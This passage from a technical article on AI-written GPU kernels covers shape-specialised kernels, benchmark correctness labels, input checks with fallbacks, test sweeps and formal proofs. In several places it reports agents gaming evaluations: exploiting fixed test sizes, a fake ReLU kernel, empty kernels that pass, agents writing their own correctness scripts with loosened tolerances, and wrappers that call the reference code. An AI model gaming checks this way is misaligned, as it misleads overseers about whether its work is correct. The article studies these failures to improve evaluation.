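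The main example of code for fixed inputs is a GPT-5.5 kernel whose loop always runs 64 times. The kernel combines five operations that follow a convolution with 64 output channels, and the fixed loop helps make it 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Kernels for the shapes a service uses

*Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) describes Proteus, a system at the software company Databricks that writes kernels for the exact shapes that occur when a model runs. In a typical matrix product in a language model, the model's design fixes one dimension and the number of tokens in the request sets another. A library kernel has to handle every combination. Proteus's specialised kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, a language model from Alibaba, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best kernels in vLLM.

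In one case, Proteus started with a single kernel for all shapes, which was slower than the existing code, and then split the search by shape. The best kernel for one request at a time reached a speedup of 1.5. The best for four requests, with key and value lengths of 128, reached 1.6. Li, Khudia and Jin call the second kernel safe for that shape but not a universal replacement. (Both speedups are below the 1.8 to 5.2 range, and the post doesn't explain why.)

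Proteus still keeps some tests hidden, because one candidate for another operation did well on the visible sizes and badly on others. A specialised kernel can be tested on hidden inputs as long as they stay within the range it is meant for.

Even when a contract covers many sizes, one design may not be best for all of them. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to search for fast attention kernels and scored each candidate on workloads recorded from real traffic. Its best kernel for one type of attention splits each request's stored tokens across several blocks, which work in parallel and then merge their results. This kernel scored 76, where 100 means as fast as FlashInfer's kernel, while kernels from two rival search systems scored 44 and 28. But it was slower than the rival kernels on 20 small-batch workloads, 16 of which had a single request. The rival kernels use one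 block per request and attention head, so they have nothing to merge.

Cao and colleagues blame the overhead of coordinating the blocks. That makes sense for short texts, but with a single long text, one block per head would leave most of the GPU idle, so splitting the work should help. Sequence length may therefore matter as much as batch size when choosing between the designs. A program that chose the faster design for each input would do better than either design alone, though the generated kernels rarely beat FlashInfer's hand-optimised one.

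### What the word "correct" claims

These arguments justify a specialised kernel only if its makers limit their claims to the inputs it covers. *KernelArc* (2026), for example, reports an agent's work on one BF16 matrix product, 4,096 by 4,096, on an NVIDIA H100, and calls this "a deliberately favorable boundary case" that doesn't show that generated kernels generally beat vendor libraries. *FastKernels* states directly above its results that "correct" means correct on every benchmarked case.

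A benchmark that labels code "correct" without stating any input limits implies that the code works beyond the tested inputs. KernelBench's first task is to multiply two square matrices, but *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) points out that the test only uses matrices of size 4,096. Someone who sees a kernel listed as correct for this task could reasonably expect it to work at size 4,000.

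One of the two kernels that reviewers for *KernelBench-Verified* cleared as legitimate is a harder case. It is part of a vision transformer, a neural network for images. GPT-5.5 fixed the length of a sum at 128, the size used in the test, but the reference code defaults to 512. At 512, the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms and return wrong numbers without raising an error. The kernel meets the benchmark's contract, but copying it into a program that uses the default size would introduce this bug.

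The label can be wrong even at the tested shape. KernelBench's softmax test uses a matrix of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, with values between 0 and 1, so no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. This is well below the test's tolerance of 0.0001. Martínez and Sorensen found that a kernel that returned only zeros passed, as did one that skipped half of the outputs. On a smaller matrix, the second kernel's error reached 0.00077, well above the tolerance. Running a fixed-shape kernel at a smaller size, if the code accepts one, can therefore reveal faults that the tolerance hides at the intended size.

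Kernels that are correct in isolation may fail when combined. *FastKernels* took 71 larger modules in which agents had beaten the production code, and replaced their components with agent-written ones too. Twenty-six of the modules (37%) then failed the correctness check. Accumulated rounding error could explain some of these failures, so they aren't necessarily due to narrow input ranges.

### Checking inputs before the fast kernel runs

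A specialised kernel can be part of a general program if the programmer takes three steps:

1. State the valid range, including every shape, dtype and memory layout that the code relies on.
2. Check at the start of each call that the input is within that range.
3. Send every other input to a general version, normally the code that the fast kernel was meant to replace.

Suppose an agent has written a softmax kernel that is four times as fast as PyTorch's. It has no code for padding, so it only works on rows of 256 or 1,024 numbers, in FP32 or BF16, with the rows stored one after another. This function makes it safe to call:

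```python
def softmax(x):
    if (x.is_cuda and x.dim() == 2
            and x.shape[1] in (256, 1024)
            and x.dtype in (torch.float32, torch.bfloat16)
            and x.is_contiguous()):
        return fast_softmax(x)
    return torch.softmax(x, dim=-1)
```

The check reads only the array's description, not its contents, so it adds very little time. It has to cover every assumption in the kernel. For instance, if the kernel loads four numbers at once, the function must also check the address of the first one, because a contiguous array can start partway through a larger array.

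Of the eight unseen configurations chosen earlier for a softmax kernel, only 16,384 by 1,024 in BF16 is within this range. The table shows the results if this is the agent's only program and PyTorch's softmax is the original. Conditional correctness equals seen-pass retention here because the program passes its seen tests and the original passes on every configuration.

| Version | Unseen configurations passed | Seen-pass retention | Speed retention |
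|---|---|---|---|
| Fast kernel alone | 1 of 8 | 0% | Undefined |
| Check that stops with an error | 1 of 8 | 0% | Undefined |
| Check and fallback | 8 of 8 | 100% | 34% |

With the fallback, one configuration has a speedup of 4 and the other seven run PyTorch's code at a speedup of about 1. The average is 1.375, which is 34% of the seen speedup. This low average doesn't indicate a defect if the agent only promised a speedup at two widths. A tester can make that clear by reporting the speedup separately for configurations inside the fast kernel's range, where it is 4, and outside it, where it is about 1.

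The first two rows have the same scores, although a program that refuses an input is much safer than one that returns wrong numbers. The Feedforward kernel with room for 32 rows had the check and lacked only the fallback. The vision-transformer kernel has neither the check nor the fallback for sizes above 128.

A fallback doesn't make the fast kernel correct. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel had a shape check and a correct general version, but it still gave wrong answers for negative numbers at the tested shape. For the softmax function, a tester therefore needs new values, including negative and large numbers, at widths of 256 and 1,024. The tester also needs to try widths just outside the range, such as 255 and 257, and should record which branch runs, because a program that always used the fallback would pass every correctness test without running the agent's kernel.

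The original code is usually the best fallback for inputs that the fixed-input code doesn't handle. GPT-5.5's Fourier-transform kernel was slow at the unseen size because it used a new general routine instead of the original code. KernelBench's developers treat a solution that just calls PyTorch's own operations as a cheat, so a benchmark that bans such calls would have to allow them in fallbacks.

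### Varied examples and compulsory sweeps

If the contract requires speed at every size, a slow fallback isn't enough, and the agent has to write general code. Showing the agent more varied shapes is an easy way to encourage this. If one of the five power-of-two shapes in AMD's example task had 37 columns instead, the agent's own tests could catch a padding bug. We can't tell from the existing studies how much this helps, and the agent can still write a special branch for each extra shape.

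*KernelBench-Verified* removed the input generator and all specific sizes from the prompts for four tasks in which models had exploited the test inputs, leaving the PyTorch code and notes on what each dimension represents. The new kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. Four tasks are too few to show that this works in general, and someone has to write the notes by hand. A model that knows no sizes also can't specialise for particular sizes when it should. A written contract such as "1 to 65,536 columns" may be a better compromise, since it specifies what the code must handle without giving the agent individual values to branch on.

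The system that runs the agent can also refuse to accept a kernel until it passes at many sizes. This size sweep can be quick, as with AutoKernel's 30-second check. The system should run the sweep itself rather than leave it to the agent. When Martínez and Sorensen gave agents KernelBench tasks, some agents wrote their own correctness scripts with adjusted tolerances, and others submitted wrappers that called the PyTorch reference. They had to ban both practices in writing and require every run to use KernelBench's own checker.

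A sweep could also run each input several times and compare the outputs bit by bit. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) tested 143 kernels with planted synchronisation faults, such as a missing barrier between threads. Their tool flagged 92, of which 90 gave different outputs in ordinary repeated runs. The other two did so only when the tool delayed some memory accesses. Comparing outputs would not catch every fault, since 28 of those the tool missed never changed the output.

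A sweep is still a sample, and even thousands of random tests would probably miss a fault at a single size.

### What three proof systems establish

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Three recent projects used language models to write proofs for the 100 single-operation KernelBench tasks, but they proved different things.

| Project | What it proved | Sizes covered | Kernels | Cost |
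|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProofWright* | No illegal memory accesses or data races | All that meet the proof's conditions | 74 of 100 | About 3 minutes each |
| *ProofWright* | The above, and the same function as PyTorch | All that meet the proof's conditions | 14 of 100 | Not given separately |
| Martínez and Sorensen | No illegal memory accesses or data races, and the right mathematical function | All that meet the proof's conditions | 100 of 100 | Human planning and review, time not given |
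| *RESOLVE* | Simplified copies of the kernel and the reference compute the same function | One fixed shape per kernel | 11 of 14 attempted | Median of 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens |

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary CUDA kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4. An agent adds notes to each kernel on which threads may read or write which parts of memory, and the verifier VerCors checks the notes against the code. If the agent gets a note wrong, the check fails, so its mistakes can't make unsafe code pass. Of the 26 kernels without a proof, 17 failed because small changes in how the agent phrased a condition could make the verifier's solver fail, and nine because the agent couldn't work out the right conditions. A missing proof therefore doesn't mean a kernel is wrong.

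Chatterjee and colleagues proved 14 kernels equivalent to PyTorch, all for simple operations, such as ReLU, in which each thread computes one output. Their method could not handle sums across threads, so it would not work for a typical softmax kernel.

The proofs hold for any size that meets their conditions, but those conditions often fix the number of threads per block, for example at 256. That number can determine whether a fault exists. Chatterjee and colleagues show a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 in which two blocks can write to the same element if the length is not a multiple of four. At most three elements are left over, so in the code as printed this happens only if a block has one or two threads. The kernel would therefore correctly pass a proof that assumes 256 threads per block. Even with one or two threads per block, comparing outputs would not reveal the fault, because the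 colliding threads write the same value.

Martínez and Sorensen had Claude models write new kernels in Kuiper, a language that checks a program and its proof together before translating the program into CUDA. One printed example computes a mean squared error, and its proof covers arrays of any positive length. A person designed much of the work and reviewed every kernel. Once the agents had built verified components that several tasks could share, most new kernels took 60 to 150 lines. Some technical steps in the proofs are still assumed, and a little unverified code connects each kernel to the benchmark.

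Kuiper doesn't cover every feature that fast kernels use. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues get around this by testing some links in the argument and proving others:

1. They run the kernel repeatedly, with and without delays, to check that it always gives the same output.
2. An agent rewrites the kernel and the reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each must match its original bit for bit in every test.
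3. Agents translate both simple programs into Kuiper, again checking for identical outputs, and prove that they compute the same function.

The proof applies to the translations, and only tests connect them to the kernels that will run. The method also assumes fixed shapes, so it can support a specialised kernel but can't show that a general kernel works at other sizes.

The team classified 31 of the 100 kernels. Fifteen matched the reference bit for bit in tests, so the team did not attempt a proof. Two were empty, although both had passed KernelBench's test. The other 14 went through the full process, which produced proofs for 11 of them. The method also worked on three versions of a neural-network component that run up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, so it can handle fast code too.

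The full process took between 58 and 344 minutes per kernel, so it makes sense to test first and attempt a proof only for kernels that pass. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend this order even for their much faster method.

### What a proof leaves out

None of these proofs covers speed. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that their kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA. A kernel could have a valid proof for every size and still be slow at most of them, so timing on unseen inputs is still necessary.

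The proofs also mostly leave out rounding error, treating the numbers in a kernel as exact with a few exceptions, such as ReLU and other simple operations in Kuiper. In one KernelBench task, each output is a sum of 1,048,576 products. A straightforward kernel that Martínez and Sorensen tried differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5 and failed the test. With the benchmark's standard inputs, between 0 and 1, the correct sums are around 262,000, so the error was about 0.02%, twice the tolerance. A summation method that tracks the digits lost to rounding reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same specification, so the proof doesn't show which is more accurate. A kernel that adds 4,096 ones in FP16 and returns 2,048 would also count as correct under the same rules.

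The rules can also be too strict. One of the three kernels that *RESOLVE* could not settle approximates a sigmoid with a polynomial. The approximation may be accurate enough for any practical purpose, but it isn't the same function, so the two can't be proved equal.

A proof also shows only that the code matches its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Chatterjee and colleagues print a ReLU kernel that computes x + |x|/2 and a specification that requires the same formula. The correct formula is (x + |x|)/2. For an input of 1, the printed kernel returns 1.5 instead of 1. The missing brackets may be a printing error, but a verifier would accept this pair because the code and the specification agree. An ordinary test against PyTorch would catch the mistake on its first positive input. In *ProofWright*, a language model translates the proved formula into the specification that the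 verifier checks, and the researchers reviewed this step by hand.

A program can still call a kernel outside the conditions its proof assumes. If the proof assumes 256 threads per block or a length that is a multiple of four, the surrounding code has to check those conditions before each call and use the general version when they don't hold.
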